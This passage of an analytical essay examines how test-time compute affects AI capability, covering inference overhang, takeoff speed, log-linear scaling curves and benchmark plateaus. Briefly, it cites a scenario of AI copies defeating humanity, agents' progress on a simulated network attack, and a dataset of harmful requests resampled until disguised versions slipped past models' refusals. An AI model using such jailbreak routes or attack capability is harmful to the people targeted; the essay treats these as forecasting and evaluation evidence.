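How much a new design matters depends on where it enters the formula. The invented curve from earlier was $S = 40 + 10\log_{10} C$. A design that makes every unit of compute worth 100 of the old ones adds 20 points at every budget, as a hundredfold increase in spending would. At Davidson's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that is four years of progress at once, well short of the ten that AI Impacts uses to identify large jumps. A design that doubles the slope from 10 to 20 has an advantage that grows with spending, from nothing at a budget of 1 to 30 points at a budget of 1,000.

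Something like the second case has already happened on a modest scale. Using published curves for transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, the reviewer calculated that the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as the 1.18th power of the transformer's compute. The transformer's compute advantage is therefore about 150 times larger for a training run of $10^{36}$ FLOP than for one of $10^{24}$.

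If the existing curves continue, they therefore give a lower bound on progress but no upper bound. Gradualists can still use Christiano's argument that a worse version of any new design will come first, but the dial does not strengthen it. Davidson finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, but still assigns about a 6% probability to one worth more than ten years of progress around the human level.

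### Gradual, slow and late

The phrase "slow takeoff" causes much of the confusion in this debate, because people use it to mean progress without jumps, a transition that takes many years, or powerful AI being a long way off. Astral Codex Ten compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the points next to it, but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. Davidson's simulations assume that ability rises continuously with investment, yet takeoff lasts less than ten months in one in ten of them.

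Gradual progress also tends to bring powerful AI sooner, because weaker systems help people build stronger ones. Davidson's model included this help, and his best guess for full automation was 2044. An earlier forecast that left it out but made the same assumption about how much training AGI needs had a best guess of 2050. In Davidson's model, for a fixed training requirement, a wider gap between the weaker and stronger systems makes takeoff longer and brings AGI sooner.

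Test-time compute has a similar effect. It lets somebody run a human-level system sooner, if only at a high price, but does little to postpone the day when such a system is cheap. The interval between the two grows mostly because it begins earlier. People who hope that test-time compute will give society more time to prepare are therefore hoping for more time with expensive human-level AI and less time before it exists. That could be a good exchange. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt to reconstruct OpenAI's strategy by two people who don't fully accept it, argues that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before, because safety researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, and governments, which tend to respond to things that have already happened, have something to respond to.

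The exchange also provides a preview only if somebody pays for large budgets while they are still expensive and tells others what the models did with them. If developers and users keep running each new model at ordinary settings, nobody will find out what it can do with a thousand times the budget until someone tries it.

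## The view that unspent thinking time makes sudden gains possible

An inference overhang is the ability an existing model would show if it had much more test-time compute than usual. People who worry about the overhang start from the same curves as the gradualists. They point out that a developer can increase test-time compute a thousandfold in an afternoon, without building or training anything, so a model's measured ability could also rise a long way in an afternoon.

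### Months of thinking from a model used to minutes

The best-known case for an overhang is three months older than o1. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay he published after leaving OpenAI, argued that models were "hobbled" in ways that developers could fix cheaply. One of these was that they had no time to think. He compared each token to a word of a person's internal monologue. GPT-4 could keep a chain of thought coherent for only a few hundred tokens, which is like letting someone think about a problem for a few minutes. He assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute for 40 hours a week, which gives this conversion:

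| Tokens a model can use well | Equivalent human work | Orders of magnitude above 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | 0 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 |
| Hundreds of thousands | A working week | 3 |
| Millions | Several months | 4 |

A smart person can do far more in several months than in several minutes. Aschenbrenner therefore expected "an insane jump in capability" from a model that could use millions of tokens, even if its intelligence per token did not improve.

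Models in 2024 couldn't work on a problem for long because they got stuck or strayed from the task. Aschenbrenner blamed the training data, since the internet contains hardly any complete records of what someone thought during a month of work. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search for solutions, because it already had most of the raw ability.

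To estimate the size of the gain, he used a 2021 experiment on the board game Hex, in which a program needed about 1.2 orders of magnitude more test-time compute to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. If a similar ratio held for language models, four orders of magnitude more test-time compute would equal about three more of pre-training compute, very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ord's later estimate for language models, extended over the same range, gives between two and four orders of magnitude of pre-training, though Ord doubts that the gains continue that far.

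Aschenbrenner also estimated that training compute and better algorithms together add about one order of magnitude of progress a year, so by his figures the whole overhang equaled about three years of progress. If developers had released it all within one year, the result would have been a discontinuity of about two years, which is small by AI Impacts' standard.

### How the predictions turned out

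Aschenbrenner was right about the kind of model that came next. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) cites o1, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and the thinking modes of Claude and GPT-5 as evidence for his forecast. He had also expected models to beat GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. Dubach puts the best score at about 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote and 94.3% by May 2026. The 60% came from a majority vote over 32 attempts, so part of the overhang was already in use.

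These forecasts were less speculative than they look. Aschenbrenner had recently worked at OpenAI, which released o1, and he added in a footnote that people were already working on models that reason before answering. He guessed correctly that the method would involve reinforcement learning, but OpenAI used it on a larger scale than he had suggested.

The conversion table has held up much less well. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the tokens that agents use with the time a skilled person would need. Its *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack, The Last Ones, that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Aschenbrenner's conversion gives 120,000 tokens for 20 hours of work, 250 times fewer.

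AISI's rule of thumb is that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. That rule probably overstates how fast token use grows. According to AISI's fitted curves, tokens rise at most in proportion to human time, so a task that takes a 40-hour week should need no more than 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or tens of millions at most. The Last Ones is a better guide, but even its token counts aren't quite comparable with Aschenbrenner's, because he counted only thoughts, while AISI's researchers generally count everything a model reads and writes, including its own earlier work each time it rereads it.

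Agents now use millions of tokens, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but they do hours of human-equivalent work with them, where he expected months. Using the overhang therefore takes more compute than he thought. The gains also come gradually, since AISI found that each larger token budget lets agents complete another set of longer tasks. It is too early to judge his boldest forecast, that an AI could replace a remote worker by the end of 2027.

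### Four things called overhang

People use "overhang" to mean at least four things. We can separate them using $A(M, m, c)$, the ability of model $M$ when used with method $m$ and compute $c$ per task.

| Meaning | What changes | Trigger | Could it be sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bigger budget on one task | $c$ goes up | Someone decides to pay | Yes, within hours or days |
| Many copies at once | The number of tasks | A training run ends and frees its chips | Yes, in the amount of work done |
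| A falling price | The cost of $c$ | Cheaper chips, better software, smaller models | Rarely |
| A new method | $m$ | An invention | Yes, and for many existing models at once |

A developer can trigger a sudden gain just by deciding to raise a model's thinking budget, and outsiders may not know about the decision. The only delay is the time the model spends thinking. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs about 28 hours to write ten million in one chain, but a thousand parallel attempts take no longer than one if there are enough chips. The gain may also outlast the task if developers can train the model on the results. But log-linear returns limit the size of the gain, because each tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount to the average score, so a thousandfold increase adds only three times that amount.

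Karnofsky's swarm scenario comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He estimated that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ties his smaller figure of millions to the size of the computing clusters developers are likely to have by about 2027.

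In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Kidd calls this a deployment overhang and thinks reasoning models shrink it. At its highest setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per ARC-AGI puzzle, and Kidd estimates such models cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than people had expected. Dividing Karnofsky's figure by 1,000 leaves several hundred thousand copies, and dividing Amodei's leaves thousands. Kidd is therefore slightly less concerned about huge numbers of copies and slightly more about a first system that is smarter than people. He says the cost of running models is falling about tenfold a year, and at that rate the factor of 1,000 would disappear in three years.

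Running many copies of a system also does not make it more able. AI Impacts compares this to releasing a new audio player. Many computers can run it, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so people adopt it gradually. Similarly, if a lab replaces many almost-human-level systems with as many human-level ones, their total ability changes little. AI Impacts concludes that copying can amplify a jump with another cause but can hardly create one.

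A falling price makes an old ability affordable to more people. Anyone who tracks prices can see this coming, but it can still catch out a regulator who has judged a dangerous ability too expensive to matter and stopped paying attention to it. Kidd notes that a terrorist group that stole an expensive model couldn't afford much output from it. Falling prices would gradually remove that protection.

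**A new method** can unlock the overhang that Aschenbrenner described, and this kind of overhang has the strongest case for producing sudden gains. Some new methods change the weights, as the training that produced reasoning models did. Others, such as context compaction, are software around an unchanged model. Without compaction, a long enough task would overflow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with token budgets of up to 30 million, although the smallest context window was 200,000 tokens. Whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the software had the model summarize the earlier steps, replaced them with the summary and let the model continue.

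Anyone who finds a better way to do this can apply it the same day to every suitable model, including models whose weights are public. The gains can be large. Aschenbrenner reports that GPT-4 solved about 2% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real software problems, while Devin, a system that gives a model tools for writing and testing code, solved 14 to 23%. But improvements like this have tended to arrive in stages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested versions of GPT-4 built on the same underlying model on METR's own agent tasks. The raw model scored 5%, the version with the training it had at release scored 20%, and a version with better training and tools scored nearly 40% by mid-2024. The overall gain was large, but it took more than a year, and the weaker versions came first, as Christiano would predict.

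### Why smooth spending could still cause a jump

According to the threshold argument, ability rises smoothly with spending, but the consequences can still be sudden. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little every year until, one year, they can reach the next island. Likewise, a mathematical proof is either complete or not, and an attacker either gets into a network or doesn't. A $100,000 query might therefore solve a problem that a $100 query can't, even though the average score over many problems rises by the same modest amount with each tenfold increase in spending. For someone trying to answer an unsolved research question or break into a bank's computers, solving that one problem matters more than the average score.

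The Last Ones is a real example of such a threshold. An evaluator who stopped every run at ten million tokens would have reported that no model could complete the attack. Evaluators can still get some warning, because the attack has 32 steps and they can see from the number completed when a model is approaching the end. Many important problems don't have marked steps, and in mathematics it can be hard to tell a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one.

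Aschenbrenner also made a threshold argument about economic value. Companies have to rebuild their workflows to get much out of a half-capable model, which takes years. A model that could do a remote worker's whole job would require little of that effort, because a company could give it an account and assign it work. If such a model arrives before companies have finished adapting to the weaker ones, the value that AI produces will jump, in what he called a "sonic boom", even if its abilities improve gradually.

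AI Impacts considered a similar idea, that a machine slightly better than a person is worth far more than one slightly worse. It replied that people differ widely in skill and that machines overtake them on different tasks at different times, so there is no single point at which machines become better than people. This doesn't fully answer the sonic boom argument, which depends on how easy a system is to adopt. Price may matter more than ease of adoption. If the first such worker costs $1,000 an hour, as in the earlier calculation from Davidson's and Ord's figures, few employers will want one, even if it is easy to set up.

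### The 500 m/s gun

AI Impacts' main reply to the threshold argument is economic. Suppose that guns can fire a bullet at 100 metres per second, and that a gun firing at just over 500 is for some reason a hundred times as useful as one firing at just under 500. Manufacturers know this, so they'll put effort into the faster gun until it costs nearly a hundred times as much to make. When it appears, bullet speed jumps, but the gun is so much more expensive that value for money doesn't.

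The reply can be applied to thinking time. Suppose solving some problem is worth $1 million, a model can solve it today with a run that costs $100,000, and the price falls tenfold a year. A year ago the run would have cost $1 million, and somebody should have been just about willing to pay. The first solution would then have brought almost no profit, and the profit would have grown smoothly as the price fell. The gain is sudden only if everyone ignored the problem for that year.

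This reply assumes that buyers know in advance that the budget is enough, and for an unsolved problem they usually don't. If a solution is worth $1 million and a run has only a 5% chance of finding it, the run isn't worth buying until its price falls to $50,000. A successful run then returns 20 times its price, which would shock anyone who cares about that problem. An investor who buys 20 such runs on different problems still spends $1 million to make $1 million on average, so the reply holds for the economy as a whole but not for individual breakthroughs.

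Even in the gun example, the technical measure jumps, and for a dangerous ability that may be the measure that matters. AI Impacts supports its reply with the case of nuclear weapons, which changed warfare even though their jump wasn't clearly one in cost-effectiveness. It calls the reply a theoretical argument and says it doesn't know how well supported the argument is.

### An option that nobody had used

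AI Impacts also replied to the idea that a bigger brain, or more hardware, brings outsized gains. If spending more on hardware is such a cheap way to do better, developers should already be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reach any given level of ability, rather than leaving it unused until the end. AI Impacts allowed that the chance to use more hardware this way might itself appear suddenly, but in 2018 it knew of no reason to expect that unless some other breakthrough caused it.

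Something close to that exception then happened. In June 2024 a model could make good use of a few hundred thinking tokens, and by January 2025 Kidd could point to a model that used $3,000 of compute on one puzzle. Developers had mostly lacked this cheap option until then, rather than overlooking it for years. People had long taken majority votes over many attempts, but voting had never let a model work through one long problem.

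This answers AI Impacts for the period around 2024, but less well for today. Once people can buy much more thinking time, AI Impacts can again ask why nobody has already paid for it if the gain would be large and valuable. Defenders of the overhang could answer that evaluators cap budgets because long runs are expensive, so nobody may have looked. *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, argues that benchmarks which report a single number hide how far longer thinking and teams of agents can push performance, and that developers' safety frameworks should account for realistic heavy use. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones did, so each release reopens the gap between what people normally spend and what they could usefully spend. The current size of that gap has to be estimated from spending data and is disputed.

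The most worrying case combines several of the triggers. Someone invents a method that lets existing models use a thousand times the compute productively, when the world already has many millions of AI chips. They could have the gain within weeks, without first building a data centre or training a new model, and whoever controls the most chips could use it most. Kidd makes a related point about theft, that a country with more chips and power could outcompete a rival even if both had the same model. But such a good method would probably have worse predecessors, each of which would use up some of the reserve. A sudden gain therefore requires the new method to be much better than the last one, or its inventor to have kept the earlier ones secret.

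If unspent compute is dangerous, it may be safer to spend it early, but in one model, spending faster before takeoff makes takeoff itself faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats AI progress as the gradual use of three reserves: money not yet spent on training, better chips and better software. Takeoff starts at a fixed level of ability, so developers who reach it by using more of one reserve have more of the others left. In the model, a hundredfold increase in training investment means ten times as many AI researchers running on the same chips when training ends, and they use up the software reserve faster. When developers use up the reserve of money three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff more than doubles. The author chose some parameters arbitrarily and warns that the model may be wrong in important ways.

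Test-time compute can also make progress less sudden. "Deliberation as a Dial" suggests that it might be safer to run ten AI researchers in 2029, at a thousand times the normal cost, than to wait and be able to run 10,000 in 2030. However, the ten would presumably spend the extra year working on better AI.

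## Why accuracy rises with the logarithm of thinking, and where the rise stops

All three views rely on curves in which each tenfold increase in test-time compute raises accuracy by about the same number of points. How much anyone can conclude from these curves depends on why they have this shape and where they end. When a model makes repeated attempts at each question, the shape depends as much on the mix of questions in the test as on the model.

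### Four problems and one straight line

Suppose that a model solves a certain problem with probability $p$ each time it tries, that the tries are independent, and that somebody can recognise a right answer. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P(k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The last column gives the model's expected score on a hypothetical test of four problems, each ten times harder for it than the one before.

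| Attempts | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 0.03$ | $p = 0.003$ | $p = 0.0003$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% | 8% |
| 10 | 97% | 26% | 3% | 0.3% | 32% |
| 100 | 100% | 95% | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 95% | 26% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 99% |

The average score rises by about 24 points with each of the first three tenfold increases in thinking and by 19 with the last, when little of the test is left to solve. Plotted on a logarithmic axis, the scores form a nearly straight line.

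None of the four problems follows that line. At $p = 0.003$, 35 attempts give a 10% chance of success and 767 give a 90% chance. Going from 10% to 90% takes 22 times as many attempts whatever the value of $p$, but the same increase raises the average by only about 32 points. The threshold argument is based on this difference between the sharp threshold for each task and the smooth rise of the average.

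The line is straight because the difficulties are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in attempts brings one more problem, a quarter of the test, within reach. A different mix of difficulties gives a different curve. If all four problems had $p = 0.003$, the average would follow a steep S-shaped curve, going from 0.3% to 3%, 26%, 95% and 100% as attempts rose in tenfold steps from 1 to 10,000. If two had $p = 0.3$ and two had $p = 0.0003$, it would go from 15% to 49%, 51%, 63% and 98%. Someone who stopped at 100 attempts would see a gain of two or three points from the last tenfold increase and conclude that the model had reached its plateau, even though more attempts would raise the average from 51% to 98%.

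### Ten thousand attempts per problem

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) ran this experiment on real models. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models tried every problem in four sets of mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times, and the paper measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On a fifth set, of real software repairs, each attempt was a long session with tools, so the limit was 250 attempts. An open model from DeepSeek raised its coverage on that set from 15.9% with one attempt to 56%, when the best single-attempt result by any system was 43%. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems. Many of the coverage curves were close to straight over several orders of magnitude when the number of attempts was plotted on a logarithmic axis, although the fit was loose on a set of formal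 proofs.

Brown and colleagues found that models from one family had S-shaped curves with the same slope, shifted sideways from one another. A weaker model in the family therefore needed a roughly fixed multiple of a better model's attempts to match it, anywhere on the curve.

Some of the coverage figures probably overstate what the models can do. Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Coverage there counts only the final answer, and many answers are short numbers, so 10,000 tries will include some lucky guesses. The team read 105 correct solutions by a Llama model to easier word problems and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, but that is weak evidence about Pythia. On the programming problems, where a solution has to run and pass tests, no Pythia model solved anything in 10,000 attempts.

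Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, started from a puzzle in these results. By the formula, the chance that a problem remains unsolved shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over a set of problems improves much more slowly, along a power law:

$$-\ln(\text{average success}) \approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

When the average is near 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by $10^{-b}$. With $b = 0.3$, each tenfold increase would halve it. Plotted against the logarithm of attempts, accuracy under this power law can look like a straight line in the middle of the chart, but it has to flatten as it nears 100%.

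They checked individual problems using the Pythia data on 128 MATH problems and data on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had repeatedly put to leading models until a disguised version got through. Each problem did follow the exponential formula. The average rose slowly because of a heavy tail, a small fraction of problems with extremely low success rates. They proved that the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if, and under mild conditions only if, the number of problems with success rate near $p$ varies as $p^{b-1}$ when $p$ is small. An 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was an exception. Its average rose faster than any power law because every harmful request worked on it within the allowed number of tries, so it had no tail of very hard cases.

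The straight line therefore reflects the mix of problems in a test rather than a law about thinking. It appears when the problems' difficulties for a given model are spread fairly evenly over many orders of magnitude. Test designers have some control over that spread, so a steeper line on one test than on another doesn't show that deliberation helps more in that subject.

### Picking out the right answer

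The formula assumes somebody can recognise success. Programs have tests and formal proofs have proof checkers, though these checks are less reliable than they sound. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the software repair problems had tests that gave different results when run twice on the same code. For 35 of the 122 competitive programming problems with known solutions, some solutions listed as correct failed the tests.

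Without a checker, the gain from extra attempts soon ends because something has to choose among the answers. On MATH, the coverage of the smaller Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The team then selected one final answer by majority vote, by a separately trained scoring model, or by a mixture of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Majority voting fails because a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will never win a vote.

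So the model's output contained the right answer to almost every problem, but users could identify fewer than half of those answers. Better checking would let them find the rest with no change to the model. This is an example of the overhang that a new method can unlock, and it explains why deliberation has helped most in mathematics with checkable answers, programming and computer security.

### One long chain or many short attempts

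Within a longer chain of thought, a model can build on partial results, detect an error and go back to the last good step. Independent attempts all start from nothing, so the thousandth has the same chance of success as the first.

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds 12% of the time, so a model that retries whole solutions writes about 164 steps, on average, for each correct solution. If it can check each step and redo the wrong ones, it needs about 22. For a solution of 60 steps, the figures are about 33,000 and 67. Checking each step makes the number of steps written grow in proportion to the solution's length instead of exponentially.

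Real agents look more like the checking model, since their token use rises at most in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. AISI found this using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own computer-security tasks. The sample includes only tasks that some agent has solved, so it would miss any class of long tasks that every agent fails.

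Accuracy can also rise in a straight line with the logarithm of chain length if every task needs some minimum number of tokens and those minimums are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in the token budget then brings the same additional share of the test within reach.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied how to divide a fixed budget between revising one answer in sequence and making fresh attempts in parallel. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 MATH problems. Asking a model to correct itself did little good, so they trained one to revise its earlier answers. A scoring program chose the final answer. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the base model solved each one in 2,048 tries, and then varied the split.

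Accuracy on easy problems was highest when the whole budget went into revision, presumably because the model's first answer was already nearly right. Harder problems needed a mix of revision and new attempts, since the model also had to try different approaches. Choosing the split by difficulty beat plain parallel attempts while using as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers instead of 256. On the hardest fifth of the problems, none of the search methods made much progress at any budget.

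When the model kept revising, it turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers had to choose the best answer from the whole sequence instead of taking the last one. The fourfold saving in compute also leaves out the 2,048 tries per problem that the experiment used to find out how hard each problem was. Snell and colleagues acknowledged this and left it for later work.

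They also found that test-time compute could make a small model outperform one about 14 times larger on problems the small model could sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, using the compute for more pre-training worked better.

Later experiments also found that no single way of dividing the budget is best. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that the best division depends on the model, the scoring program and the difficulty of the problem, and that with the right choices a model with one billion weights could beat one with 405 billion on MATH problems. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the well-known methods on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems. No method was best in every case, but for each type of model the best method's score kept rising with the budget.

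Recent models seem to make better use of a single long run. In June 2026 experiments at AISI, which also used very large budgets, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each. They counted a problem as solved if any of the ten runs was right, which favours splitting. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, splitting raised the average score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it raised the score only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse when their budget was split. Across all five tests, newer models tended to gain less from splitting.

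### What a straight line costs

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord argues that many people misread these charts. Readers are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as in charts of the number of transistors on a chip, which makes explosive growth look modest. A logarithmic horizontal axis does the opposite, and makes slow progress look healthy. If a score rises by $b$ points for each tenfold increase in compute, then the compute needed to reach a score $S$ from a starting score $S_0$ grows as

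$$C = C_0 \times 10^{(S-S_0)/b}.$$

In the example of four problems, $b$ is about 24, so every extra point costs 10% more than the one before.

Ord says that needing exponentially more compute is typical of brute force, which means trying the most basic approach over and over. The repeated sampling of Brown and colleagues is brute force by design, and its curves look just like OpenAI's curve for o1. Ord guesses that o1 was doing better than brute force, since it presumably took a long time to develop, but we can't tell from the published curve because its horizontal axis has no numbers.

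Progress, in his view, should change the curve. Moving it to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which is useful, but compute still grows exponentially with the score. A higher plateau or a steeper slope would be much better. His example of a steeper slope comes from game-playing programs. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip lines of play that can't affect its choice, which halves the exponent in the compute needed to look further ahead. On a curve with a slope of 10, a 40-point gain takes 10,000 times the compute, but if the slope doubles to 20, it takes only 100 times.

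Ord also points to a chart by METR researchers that plots performance on machine-learning research tasks against the time allowed. The human curve is steeper than those of the 2024 language models, meaning that people's work improved more with extra time. This suggests there was still room to improve how models deliberate, as well as how much.

### Where the curves flatten

Under the formula, accuracy keeps rising toward 100%, because enough attempts will solve any problem with $p$ above zero. Real curves flatten earlier when one of the formula's assumptions fails. The model may have no chance of solving some problems, there may be no way to pick out the right answer, or later attempts may just repeat earlier ones.

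To look for plateaus, McFadyen and colleagues gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, much larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. They tested the models on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, TerminalBench (tasks done by typing commands to a computer), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) and HealthBench (medical conversations, which another model graded against physicians' criteria). Each model tried each task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other half, it learned only that the answer had been saved.

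The table compares the usual published budget, or the largest where published budgets vary, with the cap in this experiment. The last column is the gain divided by the number of orders of magnitude between the two budgets.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
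| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench looks flat in the fourth column only because the cap was barely higher than the usual budget, and all six models were still improving when the run ended. HealthBench really is flat, since using 625 times as many tokens raised the score by only a third of a point.

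The gains varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the standard deviation was 11 points, almost as large as the average gain, and the sample contained only twelve problems. Some newer models may also have seen public FrontierMath problems in training.

To test formally for flattening, the researchers measured how fast each curve was rising between half the cap and the full cap, and counted a rate below one point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau. By that rule, every model reached its plateau on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam with no feedback, five of the six plateaued between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and only Claude Opus 4.6 was still gaining. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones were still improving at larger budgets. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

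In the runs without feedback, a separate model ended a run when three or more submissions in a row were essentially the same. On every test except TerminalBench, 92% to 100% of these runs ended this way. The models stopped producing new answers long before they used up their token budget. A plateau on a test like HealthBench therefore doesn't mean that ten million tokens of thinking were useless, because the models rarely used that many.

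Feedback helped most where the model could use it to try something else. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model's best submission scored 25 points higher than its first when it was told whether it was right, and 9 points higher when it wasn't. Being told that an answer is wrong gives the model a lot of information, but a user can't provide it for a question nobody has answered. Accuracy on the same test can therefore level off at two different points, depending on whether the user can check the answers.

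The clearest example of success rates that keep rising with more compute comes from computer security. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the AI security company Irregular, reports runs of up to 50 million tokens on AISI's private tasks. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, by which point most evaluators would have stopped. In AISI's later runs of 100 million tokens or more, the latest models scored higher still.

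A larger token budget also lengthens the tasks a model appears able to do. With 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that the best models could complete security tasks that take a person about 2 hours, with an 80% chance of success. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. Across models released over the past year, the upward trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecaster who uses the small budget will therefore underestimate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

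Computer security may be an unusually favourable case, because an agent finds out at once whether an attack has worked. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue at high token budgets for all software engineering tasks.

### Plateaus that move outwards

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) is the most direct attempt to follow plateaus over time. It was a fellowship project for the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. The team has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence that relies on limits to training compute, so MIRI has reason to worry about any method that raises ability without more training. Ruiloba Portilla collected published scores and token counts for many models, grouped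 the results by number of tokens and half-year of release, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

In every period, the accuracy curve flattened past a certain number of tokens. Later curves were higher, and on most tests scores peaked at larger token budgets over time. The main exception was a test of reasoning over long documents. Scores didn't consistently rise faster or slower per token from one period to the next. In most periods, the model that used the most tokens didn't have the best score.

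This is weaker evidence for plateaus than it seems. Each curve connects results from different models, so a dip at high budgets may only reflect some weak models that write a lot. A plateau near the top of an easy test may also be a limit of the test. And a log-linear curve has diminishing returns per token everywhere, so diminishing returns alone don't show that the log-linear rise has ended.

Ruiloba Portilla also made a cleaner comparison between two open OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger had nine times the training compute of the smaller. The study ran each at three effort settings, and the larger scored higher at every budget. On a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller one, but the smaller one gained more on a test of tool use in customer-service-style tasks. This suggests that a stronger model makes better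 use of long thinking on hard tasks but has less left to gain on easy ones.

The study also estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute to reach the same score. In its worked example, however, the weaker group of models needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on the science test GPQA and the stronger group needed 111,300, which is a factor of 14, or nearly 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4.

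Noam Brown of OpenAI holds that plateaus move to larger thinking budgets as models get stronger. Models in every period can still plateau, because a plateau depends on the model, the test and the method used. In the formula, a better model has a small chance of solving some problems that the old one had no chance of solving. Those problems add to accuracy at larger budgets, so the curve keeps rising past the point where the old one stopped.

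The task-by-task results from McFadyen and colleagues fit this account. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six tests analysed, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the security tasks. They also solved the tasks within reach more reliably on every test except HealthBench. They didn't consistently need fewer tokens, so most of the progress came from solving harder problems with larger token budgets, and much less from solving the old ones with fewer tokens.

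The progress isn't uniform. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. The plateau doesn't always move, either. On HealthBench it stayed below 16,000 tokens for all six models over ten months of releases, which suggests that those questions mostly call for knowledge the model either has or lacks.

A plateau can also mean either that a model has reached its limit or that it has nearly finished the task. On The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack, McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at the cap of 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably got as far as it could. Mythos Preview was completing most of the steps and had little left to gain, so its plateau reflects the limits of the task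 more than those of the model.

### When longer thinking makes answers worse

Most of the curves so far could only rise or stay flat as compute increased, because of how they were scored. McFadyen and colleagues credited a run from the moment any submission was right, and coverage counts a problem as solved after one good attempt. But a user normally gets a single final answer. When the researchers rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last submission, solve rates were lower on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

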